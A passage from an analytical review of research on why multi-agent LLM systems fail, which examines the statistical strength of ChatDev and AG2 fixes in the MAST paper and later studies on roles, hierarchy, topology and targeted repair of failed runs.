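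The fixes may still have helped. A rough 95% interval for the loop's effect runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 38, which includes both no effect and a very large one. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 25.0% to 40.6% would have required about 140 tasks per version, and the smaller rise from the rewritten prompts would have required about 370.

Repeating the runs would also have helped. The ChatDev scores have no margin of error, unlike those for AG2, and each ProgramDev score is a whole number of tasks out of 32, so each version probably attempted each task once. A language model can write a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. In the October version of the paper, ordinary ChatDev solves 33% of a set of 30 problems, 8 points above its score here. That difference is almost as large as the gain from the rewritten prompts, though the two sets aren't identical.

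Another reason to expect the ProgramDev gains to shrink on new tasks is that the researchers designed the fixes around problems they saw in ChatDev's ProgramDev logs, then tested the fixes on ProgramDev. A prompt written with a failed chess game in mind may help with that game more than with software in general.

HumanEval is the nearest thing to a separate test, and the two fixes gained only one and three problems out of 164 on it. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.7 for the larger gain. But HumanEval is poorly suited to showing the benefits of teamwork. The original ChatDev failed only 17 of the problems, which left little room for improvement, and roles such as CEO and CPO have little to discuss when the task is to write one short function. These small gains are therefore weak evidence about what the fixes would do on larger projects.

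### The changes to AG2

The AG2 experiment started with the student and assistant pair in the MathChat scenario. The researchers randomly picked 200 exercises from GSM-Plus, a benchmark of school maths problems altered to trip up language models.

In one change, the researchers revised only the prompt, giving it a clearer structure and a section on verifying the answer. Elsewhere, Cemri and colleagues explain that such a section can ask the agent to restate its solution, check it against the conditions of the problem and test it for errors. They also warn that self-checking can miss flaws or rely on vague conditions.

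The other change replaced the pair with a team of three specialists:

- The **Problem Solver** reasons through the problem step by step and has no tools.
- The **Coder** writes and runs Python code to get the answer.
- The **Verifier** reviews the discussion, then either confirms the answer or asks the others to debate further. No other agent can end the conversation.

This is a much cleaner test of roles than the ChatDev prompts, because each agent has one job, the boundaries are explicit, and only one agent is allowed to finish the task.

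The researchers ran every configuration six times with GPT-4 and six times with GPT-4o. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Version of the AG2 team | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75 ± 1.94 | 84.25 ± 1.86 |
| Prompt with a verification section | 89.75 ± 1.44 | 89.00 ± 1.38 |
| Problem Solver, Coder and Verifier | 85.50 ± 1.18 | 88.83 ± 1.51 |

Each setup answered 200 exercises six times with each model, for a total of 1,200 answers. With GPT-4, the original team got 1,017 right. The new prompt raised that to 1,077, cutting errors by about a third, while the three specialists got 1,026 right. With GPT-4o, the original team got 1,011 right, or 1,068 with the new prompt, and the specialists got 1,066.

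### How solid the AG2 gains are

Cemri and colleagues compared the configurations with a Wilcoxon test. With GPT-4o, both changes had a p-value of 0.03 against the original team. With GPT-4, the researchers call the gain from the new prompt significant, but not the small gain from the specialists, which had a p-value of 0.4.

The p-value of 0.03 appears to be the lowest this test could have given. The signed-rank version of the Wilcoxon test pairs the runs, takes the difference within each pair, and measures how unusual the pattern of gains and losses would be if gains and losses were equally likely. Six pairs have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. The two most extreme are six gains and six losses, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.031. The result therefore means that the changed team won all six comparisons, and it would have been the same if the team had won each by half a point.

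This also makes it impossible to correct for the number of comparisons. The study tests two changes on two models, which gives four comparisons with the original team, so a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.05/4 = 0.0125. A p-value that low would have been possible only with at least eight repetitions.

The averages are more convincing than the p-value. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the six runs, the new prompt's gain with either model and the specialists' gain with GPT-4o are each about five times their standard error, so run-to-run variation is very unlikely to explain them. The specialists' gain with GPT-4 is less than one standard error.

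It's less clear that the gains would carry over to other exercises, since all six runs used the same 200. A gain of 5 points is 10 exercises. If the new prompt fixed 10 exercises and broke none, that would be strong evidence of a general improvement (p = 0.002 on a test that compares results exercise by exercise). If it fixed 20 and broke 10, the evidence would be much weaker (p = 0.10). Results for each exercise would show how many the prompt fixed and how many it broke.

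The specialists' gain also depended on the model. It was 0.75 points with GPT-4 and 4.58 with GPT-4o, a difference of nearly three standard errors, which is probably not noise. Cemri and colleagues conclude that such strategies are not universal and that their effect varies with the underlying model. That seems right, and it should make developers wary of copying a team design tested on another model.

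### Whether obedience to roles explains the ChatDev gain

Even if the ChatDev gains are real, the labels show almost no role violations for the new prompts to fix. The rate was 0% in the labelled ChatDev runs, both successful and failed. In the later set of 100 ChatDev runs on GPT-4o, the annotator found one violation, a rate that would give about 0.3 violations in 32 runs. In the October version, Cemri and colleagues nonetheless credit the gain of 9.4 points to improved role specifications.

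Even with those zeros, the true rate could be around 10%, or three runs in 32. Violations could explain the gain of three tasks only if all three of those runs failed and the new prompts turned every one into a success.

A more serious objection is that the annotator may have missed most of the violations. It counted none, yet the researchers say the fixes address challenges that they "observed frequently" in the traces, and their example is the CPO ending discussions early. The annotator might have recorded these cases as premature termination, but it used that label only once in the 100 later runs. Either it overlooked the CPO's behaviour, or the frequent problem was weak testing and the CPO was just a memorable case. If ChatDev's agents overstep their roles on GPT-4o anywhere near as often as the 2026 studies found with small models, the new rules had many violations to prevent.

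Even if violations were rare, the new prompts could have helped by changing what the roles were. An agent can follow a role description that asks for little and still let a broken program through. The instruction about edge cases gave the testers more to do and targeted a far more common kind of failure than role violation. In the 100 later runs, the annotator gave 29 labels for missing or incorrect verification, compared with two for role violation and premature termination together. A tester who looks closely at the task might also catch some of the many departures from the user's request.

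This would still be a success for role specifications, but not because agents became more obedient. The practical advice also differs, since a developer who blames disobedience would add warnings about staying in role, while one who blames shallow testing would write down what the tester must check.

The researchers changed the closing rule and the testing instructions at the same time, so their results can't separate the effects of the two changes. Testing two more versions of ChatDev, each with only one of the changes, would do that. A third version could give the CPO the last word and prevent the CEO from ending the discussion. If it worked just as well, the benefit would come from making the pair talk for longer or from having a clear rule about who finishes, not from the hierarchy.

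### More attempts as an explanation for the loop

The loop has a confound of its own, because it gives the team more attempts. With a success rate of 25%, two independent attempts would produce at least one working program in

1 − 0.75² = 0.4375

or about 44% of cases. That is slightly more than the 40.6% that the looped version achieved. The calculation is generous, since it assumes that every task is equally hard and that someone can tell which of the two programs works. In reality some tasks are probably within ChatDev's reach on most attempts and others never are, so a second attempt would gain less. Still, it shows that the loop's gain is within the range that plain repetition could produce.

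Cemri and colleagues mention this kind of baseline in their introduction, noting that teams of agents often gain little even over best-of-N sampling, in which a developer generates several answers and keeps the best one. They didn't compare their own loop with it. The comparison would involve running the original ChatDev as many times as the loop's budget allows and letting the CTO choose among the results. If the loop did better, the reviews and the CTO's approval would be adding something beyond the extra attempts.

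### Whether roles explain the AG2 gain

Roles were very likely not the reason for any improvement from the AG2 prompt. The researchers restructured the prompt and told the agents to verify the answer, but left the division of labour as it was. The clearer structure and the verification may both have helped, and the study can't separate their effects.

The team of specialists tests a change of roles, and it's the best evidence in the Berkeley work on whether assigning clear roles helps by itself. With GPT-4o, the specialists and the new prompt improved on the original team by about the same amount, differing by only 2 correct answers in 1,200. With GPT-4, the specialists scored 4.25 points lower than the new prompt, a gap of more than five standard errors.

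The specialists' topology also includes a Verifier, so the simplest reading of the GPT-4o column is that checking the answer adds four or five points, whether an agent checks because of its prompt or because checking is its only job. On that reading, splitting the work between a Problem Solver and a Coder added nothing. A team with the same split but no Verifier would test this directly.

The GPT-4 result is harder to explain, since that team had a Verifier too. The specialist roles may have done harm that cancelled out their benefit. For example, the Problem Solver has to do arithmetic without tools, and a Verifier that can reopen the debate can also lead the team away from a right answer. Neither explanation has been tested, but in both, the roles themselves would cause the harm, even with every agent following its prompt.

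"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" gives a more positive account of roles, saying the AG2 results suggest that "refining prompts and defining clear agent roles can reduce failures". The data support the claim about prompts with both models but the claim about roles with only one, and with that model the roles did no better than the prompt.

### Inconsistencies in how the gains are reported

The gains have acquired a few different descriptions, and someone who quotes the paper could easily pick up the wrong one.

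The March version gives ChatDev's improvement as 14% in its introduction and list of contributions. Its results table shows a rise from 25.0% to 40.6%, which is 15.6 percentage points, or 62.5% in relative terms. The 14% matches no other gain in the table, and no whole number of tasks out of 32 would produce it, since four tasks are 12.5 points and five are 15.6. It may be left over from an earlier draft.

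Later versions use 15.6%, attributed in one place to the new topology and in another to an added step that verifies the program against the task's overall objective. These descriptions are compatible, because the loop changed the order of work and added the CTO's approval at the end. But each suggests a different lesson, and the experiment can't show which is right.

The abstract of the March version describes the two interventions as better specification of agent roles and better orchestration. This fits ChatDev, where the researchers rewrote the role prompts, but not AG2, where the prompt change was about structure and verification and only the new topology added new roles. Someone who read only the abstract would probably credit AG2's gain of about 5 points to clearer roles.

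Cemri and colleagues also state in a later version that topology changes were more effective than prompt changes in both systems. ChatDev's scores fit that statement, although a gap of two tasks is no evidence of a real difference. AG2's scores don't, because the new prompt did better with GPT-4 and marginally better with GPT-4o. The statement may be correct about the number of failure labels, since it comes from a discussion of how the fixes changed that number. If so, the AG2 specialists had fewer labelled failures than the team with the new prompt but didn't solve more problems, and a developer would care more about the problems solved.

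### The conclusion that the fixes were not enough

The Berkeley paper claims little for these fixes. It says the ChatDev changes "do not constitute substantial improvements" and that many "obvious" fixes have severe limitations. Even the best version of ChatDev failed 19 of the 32 ProgramDev tasks, and the best AG2 team got about one exercise in ten wrong.

The Berkeley researchers conclude that teams of agents need what they call structural strategies, as opposed to tactical ones such as better prompts. Structural strategies include stronger verification throughout the process, standard message formats, better memory management, and agents that act only when their confidence passes a threshold and otherwise gather more information. The researchers also suggest training agents with role-specific rewards, and later work on fine-tuning ChatDev's agents follows a similar idea.

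When Cemri and colleagues match solutions to failure categories, they list clear role and task definitions only among the tactical approaches to system-design failures. The structural strategies they list for that category are comprehensive verification and measures of confidence. So although their taxonomy includes disobeyed roles as a failure mode, they don't expect better role prompts to help much.

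The case for structural redesign is weaker than the case against the quick fixes. The researchers take the limited gains from rewriting the prompts and adding a loop as a sign of "fundamental design flaws" in multi-agent systems, but the gains could also have been limited because GPT-4o isn't good enough at programming. A single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent did about twice as well as the best version of ChatDev on similar tasks, which points toward the second explanation. The case studies don't show which explanation is right, since the researchers never gave the modified ChatDev a stronger model.

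They also had no structural fix to test, so the claim that deeper changes would do better was a prediction. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) tests it on a small scale in a case study, where an automated search rewrote a multi-agent program that had fixed roles and suffered from the failures in MAST. On ProgramDev-v1, a later version of the benchmark, the success rate rose from 40% to 47% when the search could change the agents' definitions and communication, and to 53% when it could add verification and communication flows. When it could also change the number and types of agents, it removed the verification, and the success rate fell to 30%. All four rates would fit a set of 30 tasks. If that was the size, the two gains were only two and four tasks, so they too could be due to chance.

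## Later tests of roles, hierarchy and targeted repair

Cemri and colleagues often changed several features of a team at once, so it is unclear how much of their gains came from roles. Later researchers have changed one feature at a time while keeping the questions, and usually the number of model calls, the same. They mostly find that writing roles into the prompts does little for accuracy. The information the agents receive and the rules for submitting an answer matter much more. But few of these experiments involve software teams like ChatDev.

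### Roles, hierarchy and team size in debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Priya Pitre and four colleagues had teams of three, five or seven agents work on questions about subjects including finance, medicine, ethics and code. In most of these debates, each agent answered alone in the first round, then saw the others' answers and reasoning and could revise its own, for at most five rounds. If the agents never agreed, a moderator chose the final answer. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round.

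Some teams had a supervisor that asked follow-up questions, gave guidance and made the final decision when needed. In others, each agent had a role such as evidence reader, sceptic, verifier or synthesiser. Pitre and colleagues compared pairs of configurations that differed in one feature, on the same questions, and corrected for having run 252 tests:

- **Evidence.** Giving the agents supporting text cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-step questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The 95% interval for the drop is 32.7 to 43.8 percentage points.
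- **Team size.** Seven agents did not fail significantly less often than three. They made fewer reasoning errors, but larger teams more often overrode a minority that was right (17.7% of debates with seven agents, 11.4% with three).
- **Hierarchy.** A supervisor reduced oscillation between answers, but not overall failures.
- **Roles.** Explicit roles had no detectable effect.

They give no estimate or interval for roles, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. The table averages those figures over the team line-ups they tested.

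| Questions | No roles, no evidence | No roles, with evidence or tools | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | – | 48.7% | 46.7% (with tools) |
| Ethics | 61.5% | – | 61.5% |
| HotpotQA | 35.5% | 76.3% | 72.3% |
| MuSiQue | 15.3% | 51.0% | 40.5% |

FinQA and Ethics give the cleanest comparisons, because the teams there seem to differ only in their roles. Across the seven pairs of teams tested on them, roles lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average. Each team answered about 100 questions. If the two versions of a team disagree on about 30% of them, the margin of error on that average is at least 4 points. So roles probably didn't bring a large gain, but a gain of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

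On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, teams with both roles and evidence did far better than teams without evidence, and Pitre and colleagues suggest that multi-step questions benefit from "explicit evidence-oriented structure". But the role teams did worse than teams with evidence and no roles, probably because only some roles, such as the evidence reader, could see the supporting text, while the others had to rely on the debate. On MuSiQue, the role teams trailed those teams by 14 and 20 points in the two three-agent line-ups, but by only 2 points with seven agents.

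The null result for roles may not carry over to software teams. In these debates the sceptic and the verifier both have to answer the whole question, so their roles are closer to points of view than to jobs, and the team loses very little if the sceptic does the verifier's work. But a ChatDev tester needs the programmer to produce something to test, and another agent that takes over the programmer's job can get in the way. Pitre and colleagues list software-development agents among the settings their corpus does not fully capture.

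### What the labels on those debates count

Pitre and colleagues had GPT-5.4-nano summarise each failed debate and tag what went wrong, then grouped the tags into a taxonomy. To check it, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, at first without seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors they described in their own words, 93.4% fitted one of the taxonomy's fine-grained labels.

The annotators then used the taxonomy themselves. Their agreement, measured as the labels they shared divided by all the labels any of them chose, was 0.82 for the six broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed labels. Unlike kappa, this measure doesn't correct for chance. Failures to recover from an error appear in 94.9% of the debates and flawed consensus in 83.4%, so annotators who always marked those two failures would overlap a lot.

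The label "moderator or hierarchy failure" applies to 42.9% of the failed debates, but not all of these failures are evidence against hierarchies. Of the 1,379 debates with this label, 856 have the subtype "unstable coordination", meaning that the group kept changing its mind or had no shared direction, which can happen without a supervisor. The other two subtypes, weak oversight and a bad final selection, cover at most 567 debates, or 18% of the failed debates.

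Another label, "role/access coordination failure", covers debates in which the assigned roles, permissions or division of labour led to missing information or poor coordination. It applies to 393 debates (12%) and makes up 2.7% of all labels. Such failures are closer to badly designed roles than to disobeyed ones, and MAST has no mode for them. The label also covers cases where agents simply lacked access to something, so 12% is an upper limit for role problems of this kind.

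Pitre and colleagues also annotated 500 debates that ended with the right answer, and 91.2% of these contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Coordination failures were much rarer in successful ones (14% against 53%), and so were moderator or hierarchy failures (12.0% against 42.5%).

These gaps are probably too large. The annotating model had instructions to explain a failure when it labeled the failed debates, but it wasn't given the outcome of the successful ones. A model asked why something failed will usually give a reason, so Pitre and colleagues interpret only the large gaps. Some labels also nearly imply a wrong answer, since a group that reaches the right answer has usually recovered from its mistakes.

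### Removing the roles from a team that divides its work

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested roles in a team whose agents have separate jobs. A Planner breaks down the problem, an Executor carries out the plan, and a Reviewer decides whether to submit the answer to an evaluator that has the correct one. If the answer is wrong, the evaluator returns a hint and the team tries again, for up to six cycles. In the role-free version, all three agents get the same short prompt to continue the work. The model, turn order and call limit stay the same.

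The researchers ran three open-weight models (gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B) on up to 1,600 competition maths problems, and the first two also on 574 science questions. On the maths problems, the roles did divide the work. For every model, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first cycles with roles, compared with at least 85% without them.

The study also measured how often the Planner broke its role by stating a final answer, which its prompt forbids. The Planner did so in up to 18.3% of first cycles, depending on the model. This is well above MAST's rates for GPT-4o and Claude, but the rule is also unusually easy to check.

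The division of labour didn't improve the team's first answer. Its accuracy was the same with and without roles for gemma-4, about the same for Llama, and 5 points higher without roles for gpt-oss. The versions differed more in how often they recovered from a wrong first answer, as the table shows for gemma-4 on the maths problems.

| Version of the team | Problems | Recovered after a wrong first answer |
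|---|---|---|
| Roles | 1,600 | 22.2% |
| No roles | 1,600 | 60.9% |
| No roles, evaluator's feedback hidden | 1,600 | 5.1% |
| Roles, but the team must submit in every cycle | 400 | 61.3% |

The team with roles recovered less often because its Reviewer rarely approved an answer. In runs with a wrong first answer, the team with roles submitted 1.27 times on average, compared with 3.20 for the role-free team. In 84 of 316 such runs, the team with roles never submitted. The Reviewer's prompt forbade approval right after a rejection, but that rule accounts for only 19% of its refusals. Yang, Thakur and colleagues suggest that an agent told to criticise will keep looking for flaws.

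On the same 400 problems, the recovery rate was 19.8% for the ordinary team with roles and 54.9% for the team without roles. When the researchers kept the role prompts but overrode the Reviewer and submitted an answer in every cycle, the team recovered about as often as the role-free one. So the Reviewer hurt the team by doing its job too strictly, which counting role violations would not reveal. The CTO in the modified ChatDev has similar power because it must approve the program.

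This result depends heavily on the evaluator. It always has the right answer and the team can consult it without penalty, which gives an advantage to whichever team asks most often. In a real project, a strict reviewer could prevent expensive or embarrassing submissions. The forced-submission test was also run only once, with one model.

The version with hidden feedback shows how easily a test of roles can mislead. In the original team, each agent received the evaluator's hint through its role prompt. Deleting those prompts without moving the hint elsewhere cut recovery to 5.1%, which would have made roles look very useful. Anyone who sees performance change after rewriting role prompts should check that the rewrite didn't also add or remove information.

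### Making role violations impossible

Yang, Thakur and colleagues also built a version of the team that enforced roles in software. The Planner had to write its message in a fixed format with no field for an answer, and the Reviewer could accept or reject the Executor's answer but couldn't write one. In this version, the Planner never stated a final answer with any of the three models.

This didn't make the team more accurate overall. Final accuracy on the maths problems fell by 2.25 points with gemma-4 and 0.5 points with gpt-oss, and rose by 1.75 points with Llama. Only the drop with gemma-4 was statistically significant. The lack of improvement was partly because agents often got the format wrong and used up their retries, so 8% to 17% of runs never finished. Without those runs, accuracy improves with all three models, but the researchers reject that comparison because counting only the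 finished runs introduces survivorship bias.

The format also didn't stop the Planner from working out the solution. A model that judged a sample of the first cycles found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of them, even though the Planner had no way to give an answer.

In the earlier experiments with small models in ChatDev, training or steering agents to stay in role did improve the software somewhat. The two results may not conflict. Any of the three agents can solve a maths problem alone, so a Planner that oversteps probably does less harm than a reviewer that rewrites a program. The ChatDev experiments also used weaker models. Nobody seems to have tested the same enforcement on both kinds of team, which would show whether the task or the model explains the difference.

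### Topology with a fixed budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied which agents talk to each other and kept the tools, task prompts and total number of steps the same. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work separately, agents that report to an orchestrator, agents that all talk to each other, and a mix of the last two. They tested 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks.

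The best topology depended on the task. On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator averaged 63.1% and single agents 34.9%. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which scored 56.8%, and teams whose agents worked separately scored only 17.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, teams did slightly worse than single agents, but this result is rough because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

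Dividing labour can be pointless, as one Minecraft task shows. A single agent makes a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. A team with an orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent had anything useful to do, because everyone could see the inventory and the recipe took one lookup. The team could have wasted most of its budget even if all three agents had followed their instructions perfectly.

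Kim and colleagues also report that teams of separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. They estimate this amplification from the tokens in the logs, as the extra work that coordination failures cause. When they compare the rates of failed tasks, teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

They treat specialisation as a separate question from topology, so their study doesn't test role prompts. It gives some support to the design view, since the same models did much better or worse depending on how the researchers connected them. But it gives little reason to expect a hierarchy that works well in general.

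### Predicting failures from the team's structure

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* also reports a test of its proposal to predict a team's failures from its configuration. Maksym Nechepurenko and Pavel Shuvalov had five teams, all on Claude Opus 4.6, forecast 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

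Brier = UNC + REL − RES

UNC is how uncertain the questions are, which is the same for every team. REL is calibration error, which is high if, for example, events the team calls 80% likely happen only half the time. RES measures how well the team separates likely events from unlikely ones.

| Team | Predicted REL and RES | REL | RES | Brier | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent forecasters, averaged | Moderate REL, high RES | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 | $0.10 |
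| Debate | REL improves, RES falls | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | Low REL, moderate RES | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Pipeline of three stages | Both depend on the first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Discussion until agreement | Very low REL (relative to the agreed value), very low RES | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 | $0.10 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count three of their five predictions as upheld, which is generous, because the prediction for the pipeline would fit almost any result and the team that talked until it agreed had the worst calibration error of the five teams. They correctly predicted that forced agreement would make a team worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but they wrongly expected the orchestrator to improve calibration.

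None of the differences between teams is statistically significant after correction for the ten comparisons. The paper estimates that it would take about 500 questions to confirm that forced agreement is worse than the other designs, and up to about 2,500 to confirm most of the remaining differences.

The specialist team and the independent forecasters had Brier scores that differed by only 0.0002 on the questions both completed, but the specialists cost about three times as much. Web search was off, so a specialist had little information that the others lacked. No team did better than the market price, which scored 0.152.

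### Taking one role away

A few studies remove a single role or rule from a working system and measure the effect. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team that runs long series of machine-learning experiments, with analyst agents to propose and prioritise them. Without the analysts, the team found 7 improvements in 50 experiments and produced a slightly worse final model, while the full team found 11 improvements in 71 experiments. The share of experiments that led to an improvement was about the same (14% and 15%), so the analysts may have helped mainly by getting the team to run more experiments. Each version had only one run, so the difference could be noise.

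Three of the seven improvements came from agents that tried directions another group in the team had closed or skipped. If a role specification confined each agent to its own group's area, an annotator would have to label these attempts as role violations, though they were some of the most useful things the agents did.

*EvoTeam* (2026) tests rules for handing work between agents, partly on software tasks, which makes it one of the few comparisons close to ChatDev's setting. The full system, with reusable teams and handoff rules, scored best in five of six settings. The rules alone had a less consistent effect. Removing them raised the score slightly on refactoring tasks, from 65.65 to 66.40. On another software benchmark, the system scored 36.71 without the rules and 37.97 without both the rules and the teams. These scores would match 29 and 30 solved tasks out of 79, so the difference may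 be a single task.

Some designers drop fixed roles. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents choose their own role for each task, and a team of eight used 5,006 different role names over the experiment. Even teams of 64 agents formed at most two layers of management. Role violation hardly applies to such teams, because nobody has written a role specification for the agents to violate.

### Repairing a failed run

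All of these experiments change the team and run the whole task again. In *Repair or Resample?*, Zhongwen Luan and colleagues test the narrower fix of finding and correcting only the step where a run went wrong. They ran AG2, CrewAI (a toolkit for teams of agents with roles) and Magentic-One on 200 web tasks, all with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and collected 536 failures. Their software records every model reply and tool result, so it can replay a failed run exactly up to a chosen step, add an instruction there and let the agents continue.

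The instruction depends on which of four symptoms the step shows. Luan and colleagues derived the symptoms from MAST:

- The agent breaks a constraint of the task (mode 1.1).
- The team repeats itself or makes no progress (modes 1.3 and 1.5).
- Something remains unresolved, such as a missing detail or a failed tool call (modes 2.2 and 2.3, extended to cover execution failures).
- The plan, the action and the outcome don't match (mode 2.6).

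This merging left out role violation and seven other modes. The researchers say they kept the most prevalent patterns, but in MAST's October counts, missing and incorrect verification made up 17.3% of labels, compared with 14.2% for the two modes behind the third symptom. The study therefore can't show whether role violations are worth repairing.

It does show that a diagnosis can help. The table gives the share of the 536 failures that each method turned into a success.

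| Method | Attempts | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and continue from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay and continue from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Rerun with feedback from a critic agent | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Rerun after the team reflects on its failed answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Plain rerun | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Replay to a suspicious step and add a matching instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

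The targeted method repaired almost three times as many failures in one attempt as plain reruns did in three. Replaying alone doesn't explain the gain, because the random-step version used the same replay and did poorly. But the researchers changed the step and the instruction together, so they can't say which mattered more. Testing a generic instruction at the same suspicious step, such as a request to check the work so far, would help separate the two effects.

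The repair rates also cover only runs that had already failed. A developer wouldn't know in advance which runs would fail, and an inserted instruction might make a run fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Even with the failed runs already identified, about 80% of the failures remained.

Rerunning a task is an unreliable way to tell whether a fix worked, because outcomes vary even when nothing has changed. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. Of the 54 runs, 39 failed at least once when repeated. The Berkeley test of ChatDev would be badly affected if its outcomes were nearly this unstable.

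Annotators often disagreed about these failures too, even with only four symptoms to choose from. Fleiss' kappa was 0.62 for the main symptom and 0.37 for repeated or stalled progress. In 100 of the 536 cases, the final annotation did not fully match any of the three original ones.

The same replay method could measure how much a role violation lowers a run's chance of success. A researcher would find a step where an agent does its partner's job, replay the run up to that point, tell the agent to stay in role, and see how often the run then succeeds. Replays without the added instruction would show how often it recovers anyway.
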